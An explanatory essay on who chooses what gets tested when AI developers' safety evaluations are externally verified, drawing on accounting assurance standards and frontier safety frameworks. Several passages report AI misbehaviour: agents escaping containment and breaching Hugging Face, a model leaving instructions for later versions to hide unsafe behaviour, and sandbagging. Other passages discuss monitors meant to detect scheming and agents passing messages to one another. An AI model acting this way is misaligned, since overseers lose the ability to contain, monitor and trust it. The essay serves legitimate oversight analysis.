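# Who decides what gets tested when AI developers' safety tests are externally verified

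## What an attestation vouches for and what it leaves to the developer

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test those models for dangers such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Their own staff run most of the tests. Outsiders have reason to doubt a company's tests of its own models, so some developers also let an independent body check the work. The checkers may rerun some of the tests, examine the methods, or review how the developer reasoned from the results to a decision to release the model.

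An attestation can show that the developer ran its tests properly and reported them truthfully. The developer has usually chosen which dangers to test for before the checkers arrive, and the attestation does not show whether it chose the right ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information.

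AI assessment has no settled vocabulary for this problem, but accountancy does, because accountants have long checked claims their own clients make. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's ISAE 3000 is the main international standard for checking claims other than past financial statements. Two national editions, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020) and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), use the same core definitions.

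### The parties and the claim

Every engagement under ISAE 3000 has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for what is being examined, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users make decisions based on the result. In AI testing these are the developer, the verifier and the reader, who might be a regulator, a business customer, an insurer or a member of the public. The developer often also does the measuring and hires the verifier, which the standard permits. The standard bars the practitioner from being the responsible party, the hiring party or a user of the report.

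The subject matter is whatever the parties want to know about, such as a model's ability to help with a biological attack. The criteria are the benchmarks for measuring it. For example, a developer might decide that a model scoring below some mark on a set of laboratory questions is below the danger threshold. Applying the criteria to the subject matter produces a claim, such as "this model is below our biological threshold", and the verifier then issues a conclusion about that claim.

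*New possibilities when performing attestation services* (Journal of Accountancy, 2022) illustrates the parts of an attestation with a made-up day-care centre. The centre advertises that its policies exceed the legal requirements. For example, the regulations call for two carers for every ten children up to age three, and the centre has three for every eight. The centre's practice is the subject matter, the regulations are the criteria, the advertisement is the claim, and the readers are parents and regulators who have begun asking for proof. An accountant's confirmation of the staffing figure would be useful to parents, but it wouldn't cover other matters, such as the food.

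### Who does the measuring

In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner measures the subject matter against the criteria. The practitioner gathers evidence and concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions large enough to matter to the reader. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring and reports the outcome. If the practitioner produced the measurement, the developer cannot turn the engagement into an attestation by adopting the figures as its own.

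In the United States, "attestation" is a broader term that covers several services. In 2020 the accountants' professional body, the AICPA (2020), added a "direct examination", in which the responsible party does not have to measure anything. The narrower international sense is the useful one for AI because it depends on who produced the evidence.

Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates "fact generation" from "evidence analysis". Dangerous-capability tests by METR, a research organisation, and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, generate facts. METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models analyses evidence, and so resembles an attestation. Buck finds it odd that well-known papers conflate the two, including *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage and colleagues. This is a little harsh, because the paper does distinguish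 verification (confirming that a specific claim is true) from evaluation (measuring the properties of a system or company), though its definition of an audit includes both.

In a direct engagement, a developer can let the verifier design the tests and still decide which dangers they cover, so these engagements don't solve the problem of scope. A verifier whose contract covers only cyberattacks can design every test itself and still produce a report about cyberattacks alone. Something similar holds for what *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, calls robustness assessments, in which outsiders examine claims about a model's safety using methods of their own choosing. Testing the same claim with a different method need not bring in a new danger.

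### Accuracy and completeness

A report is accurate if what it contains is right, and complete if it includes everything it should. Verifiers can often test accuracy by tracing items in the report back to the evidence, but they can't find omissions this way because there is nothing in the report to trace.

ISAE 3000 counts omissions as misstatements, but it defines a misstatement as a departure from proper measurement "in accordance with the criteria". If the criteria call for eight tests and the developer reports only seven, the missing test is an omission. If the developer reports all eight, the report contains no misstatement under this definition, even if there is a ninth danger that the criteria never mention.

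The standard addresses this by requiring the criteria to be complete too. Under the Financial Reporting Council's text, criteria are complete when information prepared under them does not omit relevant factors that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions. In some circumstances, a practitioner can decline an engagement because the criteria are incomplete. A verifier therefore has to compare the report with the list of tests, and the list of tests with what the reader needs to know. In AI, the second comparison is harder. Criteria can come from law, from a recognised expert body, or from the company itself for the purpose at hand. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that technical standards for testing frontier capabilities are lacking, so developers largely have to use their own criteria.

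A danger can drop out of a verified report in four ways.

The developer may never identify a particular risk. If so, the company's records won't mention it, and a verifier who reviews them will find nothing wrong.

The developer may identify a danger but not test for it, perhaps because the staff judged it too unlikely, had no good test, or ran out of time before release. The danger usually still appears in minutes or a draft risk list, which a verifier could read if the agreement allowed it.

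A developer may also test too narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum gives good examples of what a reviewer should look for, such as pathogen questions that measure general microbiology when the concern is weapon-making, or hacking exercises that reward puzzle-solving more than real attack skill. Narrow testing may mislead readers more than not testing for a danger at all, because the report still gives a result for that danger.

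Finally, the developer may run the test but leave the result out of the claim it gives the verifier. ISAE 3000 describes a similar case in sustainability reporting, where a company asks for assurance on programmes with good environmental outcomes but doesn't report more significant programmes with less favourable outcomes. Readers of AI safety claims would struggle to notice such an omission because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings.

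### An invented developer

An invented example shows how much the gap can matter. Suppose well-informed people could name 20 areas where a model might plausibly cause serious harm. The developer tests 8 of them, gets reassuring results in all 8, and hires a verifier who confirms every result, but nobody tests the other 12.

Before seeing any results, a reader puts the chance of serious harm within a year at 2% for the eight tested areas taken together, and at 2% for the twelve untested areas taken together. The verified results are good evidence, so the reader cuts the first figure tenfold, to 0.2%. Nothing has happened to the second. If the two groups of threats are independent, the chance of harm from at least one of them is

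1 − (1 − 0.002) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.02196,

or about 2.2%. Dependence between the groups hardly changes this. If harm from one group ruled out harm from the other in the same year, the total would be exactly 2.2%, and however much they overlap it cannot fall below the 2% that the untested areas carry alone.

| Reader's assumption | Eight tested areas | Twelve untested areas | Total yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
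| Before any results | 2% | 2% | 4.0% |
| Eight verified results | 0.2% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Eight areas proved entirely harmless | 0% | 2% | 2.0% |
| Eight verified, untested areas mostly minor | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Eight verified, untested areas worse than thought | 0.2% | 5% | 5.2% |

The verification was useful because it lowered the reader's estimate of the risk from 4.0% to 2.2%. But a reader who sees "independently verified" and takes 0.2% to be the risk of the whole model underestimates it by a factor of eleven, even though no sentence in the report is false.

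The table's last two rows matter as much as the 2.2%, because they show what the conclusion depends on. The twelve untested areas may carry little risk if the developer tested the most worrying areas first, as a sensible developer would, but they carry a lot if it avoided areas where it expected bad results. The eight verified results look the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which case applies without knowing how the developer chose what to test.

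Sometimes the reader cannot even tell that there were eight. Buck uses "evidence-laundering", which he does not mean as an insult, for assessments whose conclusions rest on facts the assessor does not disclose, along the lines of "based on private facts, things look ok". There can be good reasons to keep the facts private, but if those facts include the list of tested areas, the reader can't do even the rough sum above.

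### Reasonable and limited assurance

Verifiers offer different degrees of confidence, but a higher degree does not close the gap. ISAE 3000 has two levels, reasonable assurance and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the company's statement is "in all material respects, fairly stated". For limited assurance, the practitioner checks fewer items, relies more on questioning the company's staff, and may not test internal controls. The conclusion is correspondingly weaker, usually that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

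Reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test samples, rely on judgement, and work mostly with evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive. Limited assurance ranges widely, from slightly more than an inconsequential gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance. Readers therefore need the practitioner's summary of work done to understand a limited assurance conclusion, and that summary is ordinarily more detailed than it would be for reasonable assurance.

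Reasonable assurance means the verifier examined the claim more closely than under limited assurance, but it does not widen the claim. For the invented developer, suppose limited assurance on the eight areas would bring their risk down to 0.5% and reasonable assurance would bring it down to 0.2%. (Accountants do not ordinarily put numbers on these levels, so these figures are again only for illustration.) Upgrading the eight areas from limited to reasonable assurance would lower the total risk from about 2.5% to 2.2%. Using that effort to test the other twelve areas instead, with equally good results and the same limited assurance, would lower it to 1.0%. By contrast, the higher AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose also widen what the auditor examines.

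Accountants also offer a service that gives no assurance. In agreed-upon procedures, the client and the accountant settle a list of steps, the accountant carries them out and reports the findings, and the reader draws the conclusions. The day-care centre got this service because its management lacked a reasonable basis for asserting that it complied with the rules, which ruled out both an assertion-based examination (the American form of reasonable assurance) and a review (the limited form). A contractor who runs an agreed set of tests on an AI model and hands over the scores is providing something close to agreed-upon procedures. A developer that then describes its safety claim as verified is overstating what the contractor did.

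### Why developers run most of the tests themselves

Even with strict outside checks, developers would still have a great deal of testing to do. One reason, as the day-care case suggests, is that whoever makes a claim needs grounds for it. Under the accounting standards, the verifier's report is no substitute for the company's own work.

The other reasons are practical. The Frontier Model Forum describes internal teams first testing whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and then, if it has, whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders who want to repeat that work may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often hard to obtain. Sharing some techniques would expose trade secrets, and others depend on infrastructure that the company cannot safely share. Few outside organisations can do the work well, and rerunning a full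 set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power.

Critics of self-assessment concede much of this argument, even though the Forum speaks for the developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential; developers already withhold parts of their chemical, biological and nuclear threat models because publication could help an attacker. They also accept that auditing costs rise with the level of assurance. In their view, company statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, and the outsiders who would be credible lack access. Buck goes further and suspects that third parties should generate only a fairly small part of the facts that bear on risk. Expertise is the weakest of the practical reasons, since the Forum itself grants that in highly specialised or classified fields outsiders may know more than the developer.

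These are good reasons for the developer to run the tests, but much weaker reasons for it to choose them. Knowing how a model was trained helps in guessing what it might be capable of, so an outsider who chose the tests alone would miss things. But a biosecurity specialist with no access to the model and no computing budget can still ask why nobody tested for a particular route to harm. Brundage and colleagues describe commercial pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow the scope of their work to meet release dates, and they want auditors to be able to define their own criteria instead of only validating the company's.

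## Where the developer's choices decide what gets tested

A developer sets the scope of its testing through a series of decisions, most of which it makes well before anyone runs a test. It decides which kinds of harm to look for, how each might come about, and what result would be worrying. It also decides which version of the model to test and when, how hard to push it, and what to publish. Any of these decisions can leave a danger out of the report, even if everything in the report is accurate.

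### Which risks go on the list

A developer makes the first decision when it writes its safety framework, a document in which it names the dangers it will track and commits to some response. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar.

OpenAI has an explicit rule for what goes on its list. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a "Tracked Category", which the company measures for every covered release, only if the risk meets five criteria:

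1. Someone can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
2. OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track that harm.
3. The harm is severe, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. The harm is new, in the sense that nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
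5. People feel the harm at once, or nobody can remedy it.

A danger with no good test fails the second criterion, however large the danger is. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its "Research Categories", which it studies but does not routinely measure at each release. One sensible reason was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI still tests whether its models refuse requests for help with such weapons, but a verifier who confirmed every tracked result would learn nothing about how much the model could help with nuclear weapons.

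OpenAI also has a second list, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The framework has a much lower bar for harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The table compares both lists with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. The Anthropic column is based on the notes that Anthropic (2026) publishes about each revision, up to version 3.3. Those notes record changes and don't list every threshold, so "not in the notes" does not mean that the policy leaves the risk out.

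| Risk | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (v2, April 2025) | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Google (v3.1, April 2026) | Anthropic (revision notes to May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Three risk tiers | Critical threshold, plus a lower one for less severe harm | Threshold for novel weapons, revised May 2026 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Listed; threat models still in development | Same thresholds as chemical and biological | In a 2025 threshold; the 2026 notes name only chemical and biological |
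| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three risk tiers | Critical threshold | Not in the notes |
| AI speeding up AI research | Tracked | Part of "loss of control" | Two critical thresholds | Threshold: AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities |
| Models escaping or undermining human control | Research only (four categories) | Three risk tiers, "exploratory" except for self-improvement | Lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness | Reports on sabotage risk |
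| Manipulation and persuasion | Removed | Listed; no tiers set | Critical threshold, "exploratory" | Not in the notes |

All four columns include something on biological weapons and AI research. They differ most on manipulation, where even OpenAI's two documents don't match.

### The removal of persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI assessed its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it announced that it would instead handle this risk through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse after release. In the framework itself, OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion does not meet the criteria for inclusion.

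OpenAI tied that last point to its definition of severe harm, and much of the disagreement depends on that definition. It is based on deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A propaganda campaign that swung a national election might cause no measurable harm of these kinds, so it could fall outside the definition even though many people would call it severe.

For Fortune, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to OpenAI's downgrading of persuasion as a risk in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that fights AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people living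 under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks in their own guidelines just as their systems were "inching up" on them.

One safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the decision, arguing that testers struggle to assess persuasion before release and that the risk is vaguer and more ambivalent than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. He has a point about ambivalence. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and chatbots could presumably lead people to believe them too.

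Google made the opposite choice five months later, in September 2025, when it added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. A representative told Axios that the company had developed a new suite of evaluations for it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google still calls its threshold exploratory. So two leading developers with much the same technology disagreed about whether to test for this before release, and a verifier could have truthfully confirmed the safety results of both.

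By May 2026, OpenAI had put manipulation back on one of its lists of risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* names it as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples, but does not commit OpenAI to testing for it before release. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage, and that monitoring after release often works better against such risks than testing a model beforehand.

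### From a category to a test

Once a risk is on the list, the developer needs a threat model that describes who would cause the harm, by which steps, and with what help from the AI model. For biological weapons, OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns a novice with basic technical training who makes a known threat. Its "Critical" threshold concerns an expert who develops a dangerous new one, or a model that can complete the whole process through connected equipment. The tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent.

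A category's tests can cover less than its name suggests. OpenAI has a "Biological and Chemical" category, but the company prioritizes biological tests, because biological weapons could do more damage, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. If a model were unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology, even an honest report on the category could miss the model's skill at chemistry.

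Google's threshold for these weapons covers help to people with low to medium resources in a set of "reference scenarios", but not help to a well-funded group. Anthropic also narrowed a claim in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. A verifier could then have confirmed that Anthropic met the standard without checking whether its security could withstand a determined employee with privileged access.

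The developer then decides what score counts as alarming. OpenAI starts with automated tests that stand in for the real danger and sets in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. If the model stays below that score, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, may recommend no further action. Slower but better evidence, such as laboratory studies with human participants, is gathered when the committee asks for it. A weak automated test can therefore give a falsely reassuring score and make the better test seem unnecessary. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves, so readers have to judge them from the reports released with each model.

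Google sets "alert thresholds" below its danger levels. If a model reaches one but Google judges that it is still far from real danger, the company's response may include moving the threshold. This may be reasonable, since a test can turn out to be too easy. But unless Google publishes its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it moved the threshold to correct a flawed test or to avoid acting on a valid warning.

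Developers don't always resolve these doubts in their own favour. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based that conclusion on expert assessments as well as test results. In February, Anthropic had found that it was getting harder to rule out that its model had reached the company's AI research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

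### Which model, and at what stage

The developer saves copies of a model during training, adjusts it afterwards, connects it to tools and updates it after release. A test result applies to the particular version that the testers used.

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model it plans to release; agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that represent a substantial advance, even if only staff use them; and major changes in how people can use an existing model. If OpenAI has already judged a model to be below "High", smaller variants of it ordinarily need no extra safety measures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models (versions trained further for a particular purpose). OpenAI also decides which models count as "frontier", and in April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the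 grounds that it was not a frontier model.

Google fully assesses a new model before first releasing it to outsiders. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if the model has gained meaningful new abilities that could undermine the case that its risk is acceptable. It may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Google compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, so a long run of small improvements should eventually show up as a large one.

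These rules apply mostly when a model is released, on the assumption that the danger begins when outsiders get access to it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues argued that audits should also cover models that companies use only internally, since a model can cause harm without reaching the public. That July, an unreleased model caused harm.

### The Hugging Face incident as a question of scope

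During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, some of the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the agents had first escaped the enclosure meant to contain them. More than one agent took part, which raises the question of whether OpenAI had tested how its agents behave together.

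OpenAI tracked hacking ability, including whether a model could break into a network, but it had no tracked or research category for many agents working together. The nearest was "Undermining Safeguards", a research category that includes a model colluding with the systems that oversee it. A report could therefore have covered every tracked category accurately and still left out this danger.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had ever tested for such coordination. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes no earlier test of this kind but doesn't rule one out. In a footnote, OpenAI promised a technical report on the incident in the following weeks. It also admitted that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs,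 which it considered the riskiest.

That gap mattered. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, which, according to Business Today, raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their enclosure and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay makes a new system look somewhat better than it is, because its designers already know what they are looking for, but 30 hours is a wide margin.

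Could tests of a final model version have revealed the danger? In principle they could have, if someone had run a large group of agents together and watched what they did. Nothing about coordination requires an unfinished model. But a test of one agent at a time would probably have missed it, for reasons that simple arithmetic can illustrate. Suppose that one agent in a thousand would find a way to leave messages for the others. A tester who examines 100 agents separately has about a 90% chance (0.999 to the power of 100) of seeing no such behaviour. Among 1,000 agents running together, the chance that at least one does it is

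1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63,

and one may be enough if the rest can read what it wrote. These figures are invented, and they treat the agents as independent, which agents in contact with each other are not. Once the first has acted, the others become more likely to follow, so the individual test is even less informative than the sum suggests.

Timing is the harder problem because the harm happened during an evaluation, inside the developer's research systems. A careful test just before public release would have come too late to prevent it and, with the same weak containment, might itself have caused the incident. A clean result for the finished model is also limited evidence that earlier versions were safe, since a developer may train a model to behave better late in the process. OpenAI accepts a version of this point. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes alignment, meaning how reliably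 a model behaves as intended, as less certain during training, so OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring at that stage.

It is still reasonable to test final versions, because they are what the public receives and testing every saved copy in depth would be expensive. Anyone checking a release decision should want results for the exact model being released, but those results don't cover the months before release. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outsiders get access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape their enclosure or contact agents they should not be able to reach, which is close to the test that would have mattered in July.

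### How hard testers try, and what they publish

Even when testers look for the right danger in the right version of the model, they can get a low score by not trying very hard. Drawing out what a model can do is called elicitation, and it may involve giving the model better tools, letting it reason at length, or switching off its tendency to refuse. OpenAI aims to test with the strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses, but it still treats any one-off result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

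In October 2024, looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting (having the model work through a problem in steps) and best-of-N (taking several answers and keeping the best). Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. But best-of-N can make a big difference. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88% of the time. If an attacker can recognise the good answer, a score of 10% would be accurate but would badly understate what they could do with repeated attempts.

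Models may also deliberately underperform in tests, a behavior known as sandbagging, which OpenAI lists among its research categories. In a statement in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that testers are losing the ability to see how they behave when they think nobody is watching.

Lack of time has similar effects on outside testers. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to test Astra for five business days before its release but got only four. A voluntary standard for such work suggests that independent evaluations often need at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed that it had done so, which testers don't always do.

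The last decision is what to publish. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its evaluations for each tracked category, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. For research categories, it promises summaries "where feasible", so it can keep a worrying result private without breaking its own policy. Google commits to less. It aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

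### Innocent and self-interested reasons

A developer may keep the scope of testing narrow for reasons other than hiding something. Thorough checking takes computing power and time. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the model activity it monitors, and reports that the wider security work has substantially delayed its research. For some dangers, nobody has good testing methods yet. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations get less reliable as testers move from a single model to a system and then to many interacting agents, and called the situation "a mess". A developer may also have reason to think the risk is small or manageable. Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach its manipulation threshold, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

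Developers also have self-interested reasons not to list a risk, because listing one creates obligations. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches "High" in a tracked category needs safeguards before release, and at "Critical" OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. A capability that the company doesn't track can't trigger either rule. Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, on conditions that include a public acknowledgement and a promise to stay more protective than the rival. Outside testers can do little to push back because the companies "have all the bargaining power", as the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR.

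Both sets of reasons can apply to the same decision, and outsiders can rarely see which mattered more. They can, however, check whether a company applies its reasons consistently. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no risk tiers for it. It also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, yet it has written them, and it estimates the probability and severity of that harm. Immature methods therefore can't fully explain why OpenAI treats manipulation differently. The explanation has to rest on its other argument, that monitoring after release works better against influence operations, but such monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun.

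## What outside assessors may examine under their agreements with AI companies

An outsider working inside a company could notice dangers that the company's own tests leave out. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outsiders in and proposed in an essay that all frontier developers give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, Amodei wants these evaluators to check that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge the same day.

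The term "employee-like" is imprecise, since a new engineer and a head of research can see very different things. Still, most employees can ask a colleague a question without permission, read the company's internal chat, and come across things that nobody planned to show them. Evaluators with that freedom could learn about a danger that no test plan covers.

On 29 September leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they committed to independent external auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its own commitment as "independent assessments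 of our safety controls". Under that wording, an auditor could check every control a company already has without finding a danger for which it has none.

A week before the Accord, Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts, published more detailed terms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they cover four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. OpenAI's stated aim is broad and includes letting assessors "identify risks we may have missed", but the work centres on safety claims and safety cases. OpenAI defines safety claims as specific assertions about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines those claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. Each claim should name the risks and conditions it covers, which makes it testable but also lets whoever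 writes it set the scope.

OpenAI wants assessors to ask some questions that go beyond whether its evidence is accurate, such as whether staff followed the conditions in a safety case and whether training rewards deception. It also wants developers to have time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and to be able to request redactions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; METR; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Transluce explained its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research explained its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table also draws on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo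 researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, and on a 28 November commentary by the AI blogger thezvi, who quotes OpenAI's post at length. The terms for METR and Goodfire are vaguer. Mother Jones calls METR's access "undefined" and Goodfire's arrangement the vaguest of the four.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers' control | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Models' inner workings, to monitor and debug training |
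| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Models | Selected released and unreleased models, and copies saved during training | Copies saved during that one run | A handful, including at least one for internal use only | "Deep access" to internal models |
| Who approves extra access | OpenAI, which can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds | Unclear; METR works within "agreed access" | OpenAI | Unclear |
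| Contact with staff | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Unclear | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Unclear |
| Publication limits | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Goodfire will publish findings; limits unclear |

All four agreements cover alignment and safeguards, mostly during training and internal use. That is a sensible place to start after the Hugging Face attack, which happened before the public had access to the model. Because of this scope, none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI has the right list of dangers overall. Transluce, for example, will look at tests for manipulation, but only as a form of model misbehavior. None of the agreements covers the dispute over whether OpenAI should test how well its models could serve someone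 else's propaganda campaign.

### How far each assessor can look

Apollo largely wrote its own questions. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published six weeks before the agreement, it listed four claims that a developer must be able to make before it can safely continue:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
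2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

UA.News reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

OpenAI adopted these claims almost unchanged, but two of them became weaker. In the agreement, the second claim is that strong tests "do not elicit" subversion, which describes the tests more than the model. In the fourth, Apollo's wording that the reasoning "would be detected" became "detectable". The company's monitors could miss reasoning that is detectable in principle. This change may only be loose drafting, since Apollo's own announcement also uses "detectable" and OpenAI still describes the task as finding out whether its safeguards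 would detect such behaviour. Readers of the final reports will need to check which version Apollo tested.

The mismatch is bigger for the third claim, which covers everything the models have done in internal use, while Apollo can look only at agreed models over agreed periods. An attempt outside those periods would make the claim false, but it would not appear in Apollo's evidence. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess, so readers should at least be able to see the limits of the evidence.

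Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. (OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", although here the developer vouches for the information.) The rule makes it harder to find omissions than errors. If an engineer tells Apollo that a test gave misleading results, Apollo can check the results. But there may be no document to check if the engineer says that nobody ever tested for a particular danger. Apollo can then only tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

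METR can set its own priorities and change its methods as it learns more, but only within a single run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It can sample saved copies of the model, read records of what the model did, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Its task includes finding failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed.

Picking the largest run is a reasonable rule, because a new and dangerous behaviour might well appear there first and a company can't easily use a rule based on size to steer an assessor away from something embarrassing. But METR will be searching where OpenAI was already looking hardest, and the gaps in July were elsewhere.

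OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October, and thezvi adds that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges about 80 incidents involving a loss of control, according to ITPro. If even a fraction of those allegations are true, incidents would be a better guide to which tests are missing than one training run. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but not yet on its scope.

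Transluce comes closest to examining whether the developer tested for the right things, although only for alignment. Its staff will review the tests that OpenAI runs after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and OpenAI has asked it to examine their coverage as well as their quality. *How we measure alignment* explains that OpenAI often creates a fixed set of tests after it has identified a failure. Tests added this way help catch similar failures but may miss new kinds. OpenAI's latest models, the GPT-6.2 series, are tested for whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, which is much closer to what went wrong at Hugging Face than any risk category OpenAI had in July.

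Transluce's agreement lets it review only "select" evaluations. If it finds no test for some kind of deception, it would have to ask OpenAI whether the test was never written or was left out of the selection. Transluce will also see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about that model. If it found signs of another problem like the July incident in an unreleased model, it could tell OpenAI and its board but not the public.

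OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, which the pilot leaves out.

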